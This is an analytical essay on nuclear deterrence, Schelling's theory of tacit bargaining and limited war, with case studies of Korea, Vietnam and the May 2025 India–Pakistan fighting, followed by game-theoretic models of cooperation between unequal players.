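Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called this the most astonishing development of the period. He counted five or six wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, including the American war in Vietnam, the 1973 war between Israel and Egypt, the British war over the Falkland Islands and the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

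Mutual assured destruction doesn't directly explain these cases, because the opponents had no nuclear weapons, but it may have played an indirect part in some of them. The Soviet Union backed North Vietnam and the United States backed the Afghan resistance, so both nuclear powers had some reason to fear escalation. That fear doesn't explain well why Britain didn't use nuclear weapons against Argentina. Schelling attributes much of the restraint to a "taboo" on using nuclear weapons. The Eisenhower administration had officially called them conventional, but President Johnson said in 1964 that using them after nineteen years without their use would be a political decision of the highest order.

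A taboo on nuclear weapons can be a built-in limit, if a leader finds using them unthinkable, or a calculated one, if the leader would use them but fears how other countries would react. We can't learn much from the wars on Schelling's list about how common each kind of restraint is, because nuclear weapons would have been of little military use in some of them.

### Competition in acquisition

The American and Soviet arsenals grew far beyond the few hundred survivable warheads at which they should have stopped if extra weapons add nothing once both sides can retaliate. The American stockpile peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how the Soviet Union greatly increased the number of warheads on its intercontinental missiles in the 1970s, and how the United States, feeling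 increasingly vulnerable, began its own massive build-up largely in reaction.

Some of this growth came from different goals. A force designed to destroy cities has a natural stopping point because the set of targets is fixed, but a force designed to destroy the enemy's missiles has no such limit, because every launcher the enemy adds is another target. The enemy also has a reason to add launchers, because that force threatens its ability to retaliate. In his memorandum, McNamara wrote that each side saw the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat, and he took the Soviet interest in small, dispersed and mobile missiles as a response to American missiles.

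Defences can also fail to add advantage. In 1966, McNamara estimated that a very extensive Soviet system against ballistic missiles would cost the equivalent of $25 billion over five years. He planned to spend about $3.4 billion over five years on new submarine missiles and on decoys and similar aids for Minuteman, and expected this to keep American retaliation adequate even against such a system. According to the State Department, Pentagon studies predicted very high numbers of deaths on both sides whether the United States defended 52 cities, 25 or none.

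By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a defensive system around Moscow. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that McNamara wanted to avoid a huge increase in American offensive weapons in response, and that he persuaded Johnson to raise the subject with the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. Later talks led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each government had agreed to leave nearly all its cities exposed. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

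Limits on offensive weapons were looser. An interim agreement, also from 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. Later treaties reduced the totals. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It didn't cover short-range weapons or warheads in storage. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. That left no treaty ceiling on the two largest arsenals, and there had never been one on China's.

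The end of the treaty doesn't in itself threaten either country's second strike. Its ceiling of 1,550 warheads was almost four times the 400 one-megaton warheads in McNamara's speech, although most modern warheads are smaller. The greater loss is probably the inspections and data exchanges, from which each side learned what the other had. Without them, planners are more likely to assume the worst.

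### Did leaders accept mutual vulnerability?

In the 1970s, Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* described American policy as based on accepting that the United States and the Soviet Union were each other's nuclear hostages. The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green disputes this in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). In his account, American leaders doubted that the balance would remain stable and thought that even a marginal advantage could matter politically. They kept looking for ways to threaten Soviet forces and used arms control competitively, accepting limits on numbers while competing in technology, where the United States was stronger.

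Defenders of the theory reply that nuclear weapons limit the value of military advantage, whatever leaders believe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1980s that American strategy often mistakenly ignored the logic of mutual vulnerability. On this view, the arms race wasted money without giving either side an advantage it could use.

Green's evidence seems to weaken the claim that mutual vulnerability ends competition, but it does much less to weaken the claim that mutual vulnerability prevents attacks. A leader who spends billions trying to escape vulnerability still has no reason to strike before the escape succeeds. The record suggests what this report calls calculated restraint. Both governments held back from attacking while they looked for a position in which they would no longer need to hold back, so their restraint could have ended if either had found one.

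### Inferring deterrence from wars that didn't happen

Both sides of that debate have to explain why no nuclear war occurred. Deterrence may have worked, neither superpower may have wanted to attack in the first place, or both may have been lucky.

Luck is hard to rule out as an explanation for the absence of nuclear war. If the risk had been 1% a year since the mid-1960s, the chance of avoiding one for sixty years would have been about 55%. At 2% a year it would have been 30%, and at 5% about 5%. Sixty years without a nuclear war is good evidence against an annual risk of 5% or more, but weak evidence against a risk of 1%. Even a 1% annual risk would make a war more likely than not over a century. Schelling makes a similar point about a single crisis. If the Soviet Union created a crisis and no war followed, it had little reason to revise its estimate of the danger, just as surviving one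 round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

It is also hard to tell whether anyone was deterred. A Soviet leadership that never intended to attack would have left much the same record as one that wanted to attack and didn't dare. The best evidence comes from records of what leaders considered at the time. The National Security Archive notes that American planners used estimates of deaths when making decisions about forces, and that McNamara explained to Kennedy in 1962 why he had rejected Air Force proposals for a first-strike capability. Such records show that officials considered the consequences of war, but not what they would have done if the expected losses had been much smaller.

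From 1945 to 1949, before mutual vulnerability, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it didn't attack the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army could threaten Western Europe, and the public had just come out of a long war, so American restraint has several possible explanations. Still, the period shows that two hostile states can avoid nuclear war for several years without mutual assured destruction.

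## Limited war: how limits are set without negotiation, and whether they hold

Two states that could destroy each other have good reason to avoid all-out war, but they can still fight smaller wars, either directly or against each other's allies. In a limited war, the sides choose to restrict their weapons, targets, territory or aims. In "Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked how enemies who are already fighting can agree on these limits.

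Both sides in a war have a reason to agree on limits, because both would lose if the war became unlimited. But governments at war often cut off contact and distrust each other's promises, and the first to propose a limit may look too eager for peace. A government may also deliberately avoid discussing limits in peacetime. Schelling pointed out that the United States would be more willing to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if it expected the exchange to stay limited. By refusing to discuss limits, the Soviet Union could therefore make Americans more reluctant to respond. If war came anyway, both sides would have to find limits quickly.

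### Agreeing without talking

Schelling argued that people who can't communicate can still coordinate if one option stands out and each expects the other to notice it. He called such an option a focal point. He asked some people in an informal sample where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they hadn't been told the place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

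Those strangers wanted the same thing, but enemies don't, so Schelling also tried games with a conflict of interest. In one, A and B each choose heads or tails without talking, and they win money only if their choices match. Matching on heads pays A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails reverses the amounts. Sixteen of the 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B's, although heads favoured A. Heads was the better choice for the B's, because against those A's it earned $1.45 on average, compared with $0.82 for tails.

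The game closest to war used a map with a river, roads and some buildings. Two commanders each drew the line their troops would occupy, and each wanted as much of the map as possible. If the lines overlapped or left a noticeable gap, the troops would fight and both sides would suffer. On one side, 14 of the 22 players drew their line exactly along the river, as did 14 of the 21 on the other. The remaining 15 players drew 14 different lines, and 55 of the 56 ways to pair opponents among them would have led to a battle. If all the players had been paired at random, about 43% of pairs would have avoided a battle. Players probably chose the river over the roads because there were several roads and only one river.

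Schelling called his sample unscientific, and his players risked no armies and could not test each other's strength. The results show that rivals can find a common line without talking, but they are weak evidence of how often generals will do so.

A line found this way need not be fair. The river may leave one commander with only a quarter of the map, but he still does best to accept it, because any other line would probably mean a battle. Schelling thought that focal points also shape ordinary negotiations. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold there, but if he retreats to 49%, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

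What stands out also depends on how people see the problem. In another of Schelling's games, two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most players split it in proportion to income, $10 to $15. When Schelling added details such as family size and spending habits, most split it equally. A side can therefore gain an advantage before bargaining begins by influencing which facts everyone has in mind.

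### Limits that differ in kind

Schelling concluded from these games that when enemies limit a war without proper negotiation, the limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, because differences of degree leave too many places to draw the line.

His main example is poison gas in the Second World War. The two sides could have permitted gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have affected them more equally than a complete ban. But "no gas" was simple enough to need no explanation. With the other rules, neither side could have known which one the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ruined the chance of any limit.

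The rule was also familiar, since the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of gas in war. But its simplicity doesn't explain why anyone kept it. The German leadership murdered millions of people with gas in its camps, so it can't have had scruples about gas as such, yet it did not use gas against the British or American armies, which could have replied in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not reply in kind. Much of the restraint between the major powers therefore looks calculated. The clear rule helped enemies who feared retaliation avoid using gas, but it did little for people who could not retaliate.

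Schelling expected the same logic to apply to other weapons and to territory. He thought a tacit ban on all atomic weapons would be much easier to maintain than a limit on their size or targets. A coastline makes a better boundary than a line across a plain, because an army that crosses water has obviously broken the agreement. Troop numbers make a particularly poor limit. When the United States supported the French in Indochina in the early 1950s, it sent equipment but no troops, a limit everyone could recognise. It could also have sent aircraft and stopped there. But if it had sent a few ground troops, it could hardly have convinced anyone that it wouldn't send more.

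He also warned against threatening to retaliate at a time and place of one's own choosing. An attack on a particular place suggests a boundary for the war, and a defender who fights back there accepts it. If the defender strikes somewhere else, the attacker has to guess the new boundary, perhaps within hours.

### Why a threat needs a promise

Limiting attacks also leaves a government with something to threaten. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished between taking what you want by force and making an enemy give it up. Taking it requires using force, but "the power to hurt is most successful when it is held in reserve," as quoted in Military Strategy Magazine. A government might surrender a province to save its capital, but it loses that reason once the capital is in ruins. When McNamara proposed in 1962 that American forces should aim at the Soviet military and spare the population,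 Schelling thought living Russians and intact Russian cities might be among America's most valuable assets in a war.

For this to work, the enemy must believe both that refusal will bring harm and that compliance will prevent it. Suppose that complying costs the enemy *c* and that the threatened punishment would cost it *H*. The enemy thinks it will suffer the punishment with probability *q* if it refuses and with probability *r* if it complies. Complying is then better if

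(*q* − *r*)*H* > *c*.

Suppose the enemy would lose 10 by conceding and 100 by being punished, and is 90% sure that refusing will bring punishment. If it sees a 5% chance of punishment after complying, complying reduces its expected punishment by 85, so it gives in. If it sees an 85% chance, complying reduces its expected punishment by only 5, so it refuses, although it is just as sure as before that the threat is real. Doubling the punishment would raise that reduction only to 10, which equals the loss from conceding and so is still not enough. Making the promise not to punish compliance one percentage point more believable helps exactly as much as making the threat one point more believable.

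The promise to stop is especially important in what Schelling called compellence, which means making an enemy do something rather than deterring it from acting. Compellence usually involves starting some harmful action that will stop when the enemy complies, so the enemy has to believe that it will stop. A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, but compellence also needs a deadline, or the enemy can put off complying forever.

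### Korea, 1950–53

The line at the centre of the Korean War was largely arbitrary. According to *Game Theory and Nuclear Stability in Northeast Asia* (Ice, Scouras and colleagues, 2019), two American staff officers chose it in August 1945, when Soviet and American forces were about to occupy the peninsula. The officers looked for a natural boundary just north of Seoul, found none, and picked the 38th parallel from a *National Geographic* map. The Soviets accepted it. Within a few years each side had its own government, and each government claimed the whole country.

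In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South and drove the defenders back to an area around the port of Pusan. American forces under United Nations command landed behind the invaders at Inchon in September, and the North Korean army retreated.

The UN originally intervened in Korea to repel the invasion. After Inchon, the American-led forces pressed north to destroy the northern government and unite the country. Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, traces the change from liberating the South without unification to seeing unification as a tempting possibility. The value of a united Korea had not changed in those weeks, but unification had come within reach.

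China had warned that it would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. According to Ice and colleagues, China's leader, Mao Zedong, finally decided to do so because he feared that victorious American troops might continue across the Yalu River, Korea's border with China, and try to overthrow his government. In the terms used above, *r* was too high. China saw a serious chance of being attacked even if it stayed out, and American assurances did little to change that, as often happens when a much stronger state gives them. In October about 200,000 Chinese soldiers crossed the Yalu. They drove the UN forces south again and took Seoul.

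The war then stopped expanding, and several limits held to the end.

| Possible limit | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| **The 38th parallel** | North Korea crossed it in June 1950, UN forces in the autumn and China that winter. The front later settled near it. |
| **No Chinese troops** | China crossed this line in October 1950, calling its soldiers volunteers. |
| **Chinese territory** | The United States did not bomb the air bases in Manchuria from which its enemies flew. |
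| **Bases outside Korea** | China and the Soviet Union did not attack American bases in Japan. |
| **Nuclear weapons** | The United States did not use them. |

The limits that held fit Schelling's rule, since a bomb is either atomic or it isn't, and an aircraft either crosses the Yalu or doesn't. Some also depended on discretion. Soviet pilots fought American ones over North Korea, and neither government made this public during the war. Calling the Chinese troops volunteers may have served a similar purpose, because it let both sides avoid declaring war.

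The commander, General Douglas MacArthur, opposed these limits. He asked for authority to use nuclear weapons and wanted to widen the war to defeat China. President Truman dismissed him in April 1951. American commitments elsewhere set another limit. *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* (Rosen, 1982) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, decided in December 1950 to send no more reinforcements to Korea because Europe came first. The army would have to hold with the troops it had or leave.

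Even with these limits, the Korean War killed millions of people, most of them Korean, and American bombing destroyed most of North Korea's cities. The armistice came only in July 1953, more than two years after the front had settled. Both sides had refused to compromise over the return of prisoners, which Military Strategy Magazine describes as a zero-sum issue in a war that wasn't zero-sum in most other respects.

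### Why a war might stop growing

Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, model how a war can start and then stay limited. A challenger decides whether to start a conflict. If it does, the defender can concede, resist at the same level or escalate across a line that both sides recognise. If the defender resists at the same level, the challenger can escalate, and the defender then decides whether to escalate too. Their numerical example uses these payoffs.

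| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No conflict** | 60 | 100 |
| **Defender concedes** | 100 | 50 |
| **Limited war** | 40 | 60 or 40 |
| **Only the challenger escalates** | 45 | 20 |
| **Only the defender escalates** | 20 | 90 |
| **All-out war** | 25 or 0 | 30 or 0 |

Where there are two numbers, the higher one belongs to a state that would rather fight at that level than back down.

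Limited war never happens in this model if each side knows the other's payoffs. A challenger that expects resistance leaves things alone, because that gives it 60 and fighting would give it 40. A challenger that expects a concession starts the conflict, and the other side concedes without a war.

A limited war therefore starts with a mistake. If the challenger expects the defender either to concede or to resist at the same level, starting a conflict is worthwhile when the chance of a concession is more than one in three. If the defender resists, the challenger can settle for 40 or escalate, which brings 45 if the defender backs down and at most 25 if it doesn't. Escalating is then worthwhile only if the chance that the defender will match it is below one in four. But a defender that has just shown unexpected willingness to fight is probably willing to fight harder, so the challenger does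 not escalate.

Kilgour and Zagare apply this to Korea, with the UN Command as challenger and China as defender. The UN forces advanced because they thought Chinese intervention unlikely. When China intervened, they re-examined their aims, and within days the American defence secretary, George Marshall, decided to try to limit the war. Kilgour and Zagare see a similar surprise in the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet Union met an unexpectedly severe American response and withdrew.

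The model fits the timing of the American change of mind well. But it assumes that both sides recognise the same line, so it needs something like Schelling's focal points to explain where the line comes from. It also leaves out states that prefer a limited war to peace, as Prussia did when it attacked Austria in 1866. Whenever the model has an equilibrium with a limited war, it also has one without, so it can't predict when such a war will occur.

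### Vietnam and the failure of gradual pressure

The Korean War supports Schelling's claim that enemies can limit a war without a treaty. The Vietnam War tested another of his ideas, that a state can coerce an enemy by hurting it a little and threatening to hurt it more.

In Rosen's account, American officials in 1961 and 1962 mostly discussed how to defeat the guerrillas in South Vietnam. By 1964 the South was losing badly. Robert McNamara had earlier estimated that it would take about 208,000 American troops to make a difference. President Johnson was unwilling to lose South Vietnam or to send that many troops, and Rosen thinks signals to North Vietnam appealed to him as an easy way to avoid the choice. The State Department, for example, recommended sending twelve fighter aircraft to Thailand mainly as a signal, though the American embassy in Laos thought the planes would do little to stop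 infiltration.

In November 1964 a group of officials set out three options for the United States: continue as before, bomb North Vietnam heavily until it gave in, or increase the pressure gradually while offering to stop and negotiate. Johnson's conduct of the war came closest to the third. From 1965 to 1968 the Rolling Thunder air campaign hit a slowly growing list of targets in the North, with repeated pauses to allow for talks. The campaign didn't make North Vietnam give up the war in the South.

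The condition for coercion suggests why. With its pauses and its offers to stop, the United States had given Hanoi some reason to believe that compliance would bring relief, so *r* was probably not the main problem. But *c* was enormous, because Hanoi would have had to give up uniting the country, and the bombing didn't threaten enough harm to outweigh that. Hanoi also bore heavy losses in the South, where the communist side lost 291,000 soldiers in 1968 and replaced them with 298,000.

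A movement can rationally keep fighting if it values its goal more than everything its enemy is prepared to destroy. Military Strategy Magazine quotes Schelling as saying later that the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, "weren't rational", but their refusal to give in doesn't show this.

The campaign also went against Schelling's own rule that a limit should stand out. The target list grew gradually, and so did the American force. There were 685 American soldiers in South Vietnam in 1961, and by the end of 1967 Johnson had authorised 525,000. No number in between was an obvious place to stop, as Schelling had said of ground troops in Indochina. Hanoi could not tell whether the next step would be the last, or whether the current one was meant seriously.

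Some of the signals were probably too subtle for anyone to read. When the first Marines were about to land in 1965, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, tried to send a lighter airborne brigade instead. The Pentagon's history infers that he thought heavy units would suggest that the Americans meant to stay. The American commander, General William Westmoreland, claimed that McNaughton also opposed bombing the North's new anti-aircraft missile sites before they were finished, on the theory that the North would take this as a signal not to use the missiles. The North did use them. Westmoreland was bitter, though, and seems to have heard the story about McNaughton second-hand.

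Slantchev gives a more general reason to distrust such gestures. In his theory, military threats can be very effective, but they are expensive because they must involve enough force to make a difference in an actual fight. A token deployment therefore can't replace a substantial one. But a government that must commit nearly as much as a war would require to make its threat believable may decide that it might as well fight.

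The extent of Schelling's responsibility is disputed. He advised McNaughton but later denied that his theories had directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. Rosen's criticism is aimed at the theory as much as at any adviser. He argues that by treating war as a kind of bargaining, the theory distracted officials from how to win on the battlefield, led them to choose measures they knew the public might reject, and helped them put off hard decisions. He thinks a government should set a clear mission and a firm limit on resources, then leave its commanders to work within them. When Johnson refused to send more troops, Westmoreland finally knew what he had to work with and began preparing the South Vietnamese to take over the fighting.

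Rosen admits that the heavier bombing the military wanted wouldn't have ended the war on favourable terms either, so we can't conclude that the strategy failed because it was gradual. Perhaps no amount of bombing the United States was willing to carry out would have been enough.

The limits on the war, by contrast, largely held. Johnson kept personal control of the targets so that he could ease off if China threatened to retaliate. The United States never invaded North Vietnam, and China, which sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to help the North, never sent infantry to fight the Americans as it had in Korea. Vietnam is strong evidence against relying on small doses of pain to make a determined enemy give up its main goal, but much weaker evidence against the claim that enemies can keep a war limited.

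### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Both sides in Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers, but only one had nuclear weapons itself. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in May 2025. The fighting followed an attack on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. It said that all were militant camps, that it had hit no military facilities and that its action was "focused, measured and non-escalatory". India was trying to announce a limit on the kind of target it would hit, in effect telling Pakistan that the two armed forces need not fight each other. Pakistan didn't accept the distinction. It said the strikes had killed civilians, and it claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft that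 night.

The announced limit lasted about a day. Both sides then used drones and shelled each other across the line that divides Kashmir, and India attacked Pakistani air defences. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. Pakistan fired at military bases in India. A ceasefire took effect that afternoon.

Other limits held. Neither side sent in ground troops or used nuclear weapons, and by most accounts the pilots in the main air battle fired long-range missiles without crossing the border. These limits marked differences in kind rather than degree, as Schelling would have predicted. But so did the distinction between militant camps and military bases, and it collapsed almost at once. Even a clear limit is unstable if keeping to it would leave one side with a loss it can't accept. India's proposed limit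 would have required Pakistan to accept the attack on its territory without striking back.

The two governments still disagree about what happened. President Trump announced the ceasefire first and said the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two militaries had agreed to it directly. Pakistan later raised its claim of Indian aircraft shot down to six. India at first gave no details, then acknowledged at the end of May that it had lost some aircraft, without giving a number. In August its air force chief claimed that India had shot down six Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

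The confusion may have helped to end the fighting, because each government could tell its public it had won. It may also make the next crisis more dangerous, since each side could enter it believing it had come out ahead in the last one. India's strikes have also gone further with each crisis, passing the limit that held in the one before. After an attack on its soldiers in 2016, India announced a raid just across the dividing line in Kashmir. In 2019 it bombed a target beyond Kashmir, in Pakistan itself, and in 2025 it hit sites in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and then air bases.

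### The stability–instability paradox

Strategists have long suspected that nuclear weapons encourage limited war. If each side is confident that the other won't start a nuclear war over something minor, each can risk a minor war more easily. This is called the stability–instability paradox. In a talk summarised by Ice and colleagues, the game theorist Barry O'Neill traced the idea back at least to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart, who thought the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who often gets credit for the paradox, treated it as a familiar view and said that one could argue the opposite.

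A simple calculation shows why both views are possible. Suppose a state could gain *g* from a small war, which has a probability *p* of growing into an all-out war that would cost it *L*. The small war looks worthwhile if

*g* > *pL*.

Suppose that before either side has nuclear weapons, an all-out war would bring a loss of 100 and a small war has a 10% chance of causing one. A small war is then worth starting only if the gain exceeds 10. If nuclear weapons raise the loss to 1,000 and the risk stays at 10%, the gain must exceed 100. If both sides become so careful that the risk falls to 0.5%, the gain need only exceed 5. The paradox holds only if the risk of escalation falls by a larger factor than the loss from all-out war rises.

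O'Neill's first model matches the case in which the risk doesn't fall. Two states compete for a prize, and disaster will strike both at some random moment if neither has given up by then. Each chooses how long to hold out. The worse the disaster would be, the sooner both give up, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

His second model allows for a limit on violence. The longer the two sides fight, the more each has to pay, and the one that holds out longer wins the prize. Each side's value for the prize is somewhere between 0 and 1, and the other side doesn't know it. Without any limit, a side that values the prize at *v* gives up when its costs reach

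−*v* − ln(1 − *v*).

If the prize is worth 0.5 to one side, that side gives up after spending 0.19. If the prize is worth 0.9 to it, it may go on until it has spent 1.40, more than the prize is worth, because it can't recover what it has already spent and the other side might be about to quit.

Suppose that neither side will let its costs go above a cap, and that if both reach it, each gets half the prize on average. Some sides that would have given up shortly before the cap now hold out until they reach it. With a cap of 0.5, and all values of the prize between 0 and 1 equally likely, the chance that both sides are still fighting when costs reach 0.5 rises from 9% to 22%. The cap lengthens middling wars but cuts off the longest ones, so O'Neill's conclusion that caps make wars longer is only partly right. In this example, the average cost at which the war ends falls slightly, from 0.167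 to 0.150. If mutual fear of nuclear war works like a cap, we should expect more wars to reach the limit and none to go far beyond it.

The history of India and Pakistan somewhat fits this pattern. They fought full-scale wars in 1965 and 1971, before either had a nuclear arsenal. Since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they have fought a smaller war in the mountains around Kargil in 1999 and several shorter clashes, but nothing on the scale of 1971. One pair of countries can't settle the question, especially since they had many reasons to fight over Kashmir before 1998. The paradox also seems able to work for both sides. Many Indians believe that nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder in supporting militants, but India has since found ways to strike back without provoking a nuclear response.

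### Limited aims or only limited means

The political scientist Robert Osgood, whose book *Limited War* (1957) helped found the theory, described limited war as war in which policy rather than capability constrains a state's goals and resources. Rosen objects that this doesn't separate limited wars from total ones. Allied commanders in Italy and Burma during the Second World War also had rationed resources, because other fronts had priority, yet the Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, an unlimited aim.

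A state that fights with limited means may still have unlimited aims, and its conduct during the war often won't show whether it does. The best evidence is what it does when the constraint on it weakens. In Korea, the United States appeared to have a limited aim until the North Korean army collapsed, and then it tried to unite the country. It returned to its earlier aim only after China drove its forces back. Both Korean governments had wanted the whole peninsula from the start but lacked the strength to take it.

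North Vietnam's aims were never limited either. In the Paris agreement of January 1973 it accepted a ceasefire that left the South Vietnamese government in place, and the remaining American troops went home. Both Vietnamese sides soon broke the ceasefire, but the North put off an all-out offensive until it was fairly sure the Americans wouldn't come back. In the spring of 1975 it conquered the South in less than two months.

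## Unequal players in repeated games

In the repeated games described so far, both players had the same payoffs, so each had as much to fear from retaliation as the other. A capability asymmetry, which is a difference in what each side can do to or for the other, changes that. Suppose a farmer with a tractor and a neighbour with a spade spend a day each month working on each other's land. Both give up a day, but the tractor gets far more done. If the farmer stops coming, the neighbour loses much of his harvest. Under Tit for Tat, the neighbour can retaliate only by stopping too, and the farmer then loses just a little digging.

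### How much inequality reciprocity can bear

*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models inequality with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means giving up *c* to help the other player. Help from the strong player is worth (1 + α)*b* to the weak one, and help from the weak player is worth (1 − α)*b* to the strong one, where α, between 0 and 1, measures the inequality. If both help, their combined gain is 2*b* − 2*c* whatever α is, so inequality changes only how they share it. The strong player gets the smaller share because the help it gives is worth more than the help it receives.

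Suppose the weak player uses Tit for Tat. If the strong player always helps, it gains (1 − α)*b* − *c* in every round. If it never helps, it receives help once, worth (1 − α)*b*, and then nothing. Helping is at least as good if

δ ≥ *c*/((1 − α)*b*).

The weak player's condition is the same with 1 + α in place of 1 − α, so it is easier to meet. The table uses *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.4.

| Inequality, α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
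| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Strong player's gain per round if both help** | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **Weak player's gain per round if both help** | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| **δ that deters the strong player** | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.80 | none | none |
| **δ that deters the weak player** | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Once α reaches 0.6, the strong player gains no more from the weak player's help than it gives up by helping, so it has nothing to lose when the weak player retaliates. Permanent retaliation would work no better than Tit for Tat. Both need the same δ in this game, because the gain from not helping is always *c*. Meanwhile, the weak player becomes easier to deter as α rises.

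Colnaghi and colleagues also let each player be strong in some matches and weak in others. The threshold doesn't change, even for a player who will soon be weak. Such a player has no added reason to treat weak partners better, because it will depend on different partners later, and in this model nobody hears about what it did.

### Deals that are still possible

The threshold applies to a deal in which both players help in every round. The folk theorem allows many other deals, as long as each player gets more than its minmax payoff, which is 0 here because either player can refuse to help. At an α of 0.7, for example, the weak player could help in every round and the strong player in every second round. The strong player would gain 0.1 a round and the weak player 0.45. Permanent retaliation can enforce this deal if δ is at least about 0.76.

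As inequality grows, the possible deals become worse for the weak player. If the weak player always helps, the strong player loses by helping in more than 75% of rounds at an α of 0.7, or more than 25% at an α of 0.9. At 0.9, the weak player needs help in at least 21% of rounds to avoid a loss, so little room is left for a deal. A deal is possible only if α² + (*c*/*b*)² is less than 1, which here means an α below about 0.92. At 0.95, the weak player would have to help eight times, losing 3.2 in total, to make up for the strong player's loss from helping once, which gains the weak player only 1.95.

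Colnaghi and colleagues conclude that reciprocity requires a fairly equal distribution of the benefits of cooperation. This goes further than their model supports, because its players can choose only between Tit for Tat and always defecting, which excludes strategies such as helping every second time. Their results show only that inequality prevents equal contributions. When α is between 0.6 and 0.92, the players could still cooperate with unequal contributions.

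### The snowdrift game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a weak player whose partner doesn't help is better off not helping either, but this isn't true of every contest. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift, and the road opens if at least one of them shovels. Clearing the drift takes 0.8 units of work, which they can share. With an α of 0.5, an open road is worth 0.5 to the strong driver and 1.5 to the weak one. Each cell lists the strong driver's payoff first.

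| Snowdrift game | Weak driver shovels | Weak driver waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Strong driver shovels** | 0.1, 1.1 | −0.3, 1.5 |
| **Strong driver waits** | 0.5, 0.7 | 0, 0 |

With equal drivers this would be a game of chicken, but here the strong driver does better by waiting, whatever the weak one does. The weak driver then does best to clear the road alone, because it gets 0.7 that way and nothing if both wait. It could threaten to leave the road blocked, but it would lose more than the strong driver if it carried out the threat.

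Colnaghi and colleagues found that a strategy of cooperating with equal and stronger players and defecting against weaker ones can be stable in this game. With the numbers used here, it is stable for any δ between 0.4 and 0.8. It is never stable in the prisoner's dilemma, because a weak player who helps a strong defector loses 0.4 and would do better to stop. Their players use Tit for Tat against a stronger player, so they clear the road alone once and then leave it blocked, which is less accommodating than the best response. In their simulations, cooperation declined with inequality in both games.

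### Unequal pay in the laboratory

People also have trouble cooperating when inequality leaves the threshold unchanged. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007), 54 students each played 40 rounds with the same partner. In one version both players got 12 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 18 for defecting against a cooperator. In another, all payoffs were a third lower. In the unequal version, one player had the high payoffs and the other the low ones.

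The students cooperated in 59% of their moves with high payoffs, 70% with low payoffs and only 39% with unequal payoffs. Eleven of the 18 equal pairs cooperated for more than 20 rounds in a row, compared with one of the nine unequal pairs. Yet lowering all of one player's payoffs by a third doesn't affect that player's incentives. In all three versions, a δ of 1/2 is enough for Tit for Tat or permanent retaliation to deter either player from defecting.

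The more likely cause is that the players disagreed about what was fair. Mutual cooperation gave 12 to one player and 8 to the other, and low-paid players broke it off nine times, compared with twice for high-paid players. Both could have averaged 9 a round if the low-paid player had defected every fourth round and the other had not retaliated, but no pair managed this. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds and earned 9 and 6 a round, less for both than steady cooperation. Low-paid players who care about the gap as well as their own earnings are playing something closer to a zero-sum game.

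Each version had only nine pairs, so the evidence is fairly thin, and the difference between the unequal version and the high-paying equal one could be chance. Most earlier experiments had similar results. In one from 1973, cited by Beckenkamp and colleagues, Sheposh and Gallo found that tripling one player's payoffs reduced cooperation from 39% to 31%, again mainly because the low-paid players cooperated less. But Schellenberg found no significant difference in another early experiment.

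### The power to replace a partner

Extortion usually fails between people of equal power, as it did between programs in the tournaments. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every person they met but earned less than the generous partners did. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, even though this reduced their own earnings too.

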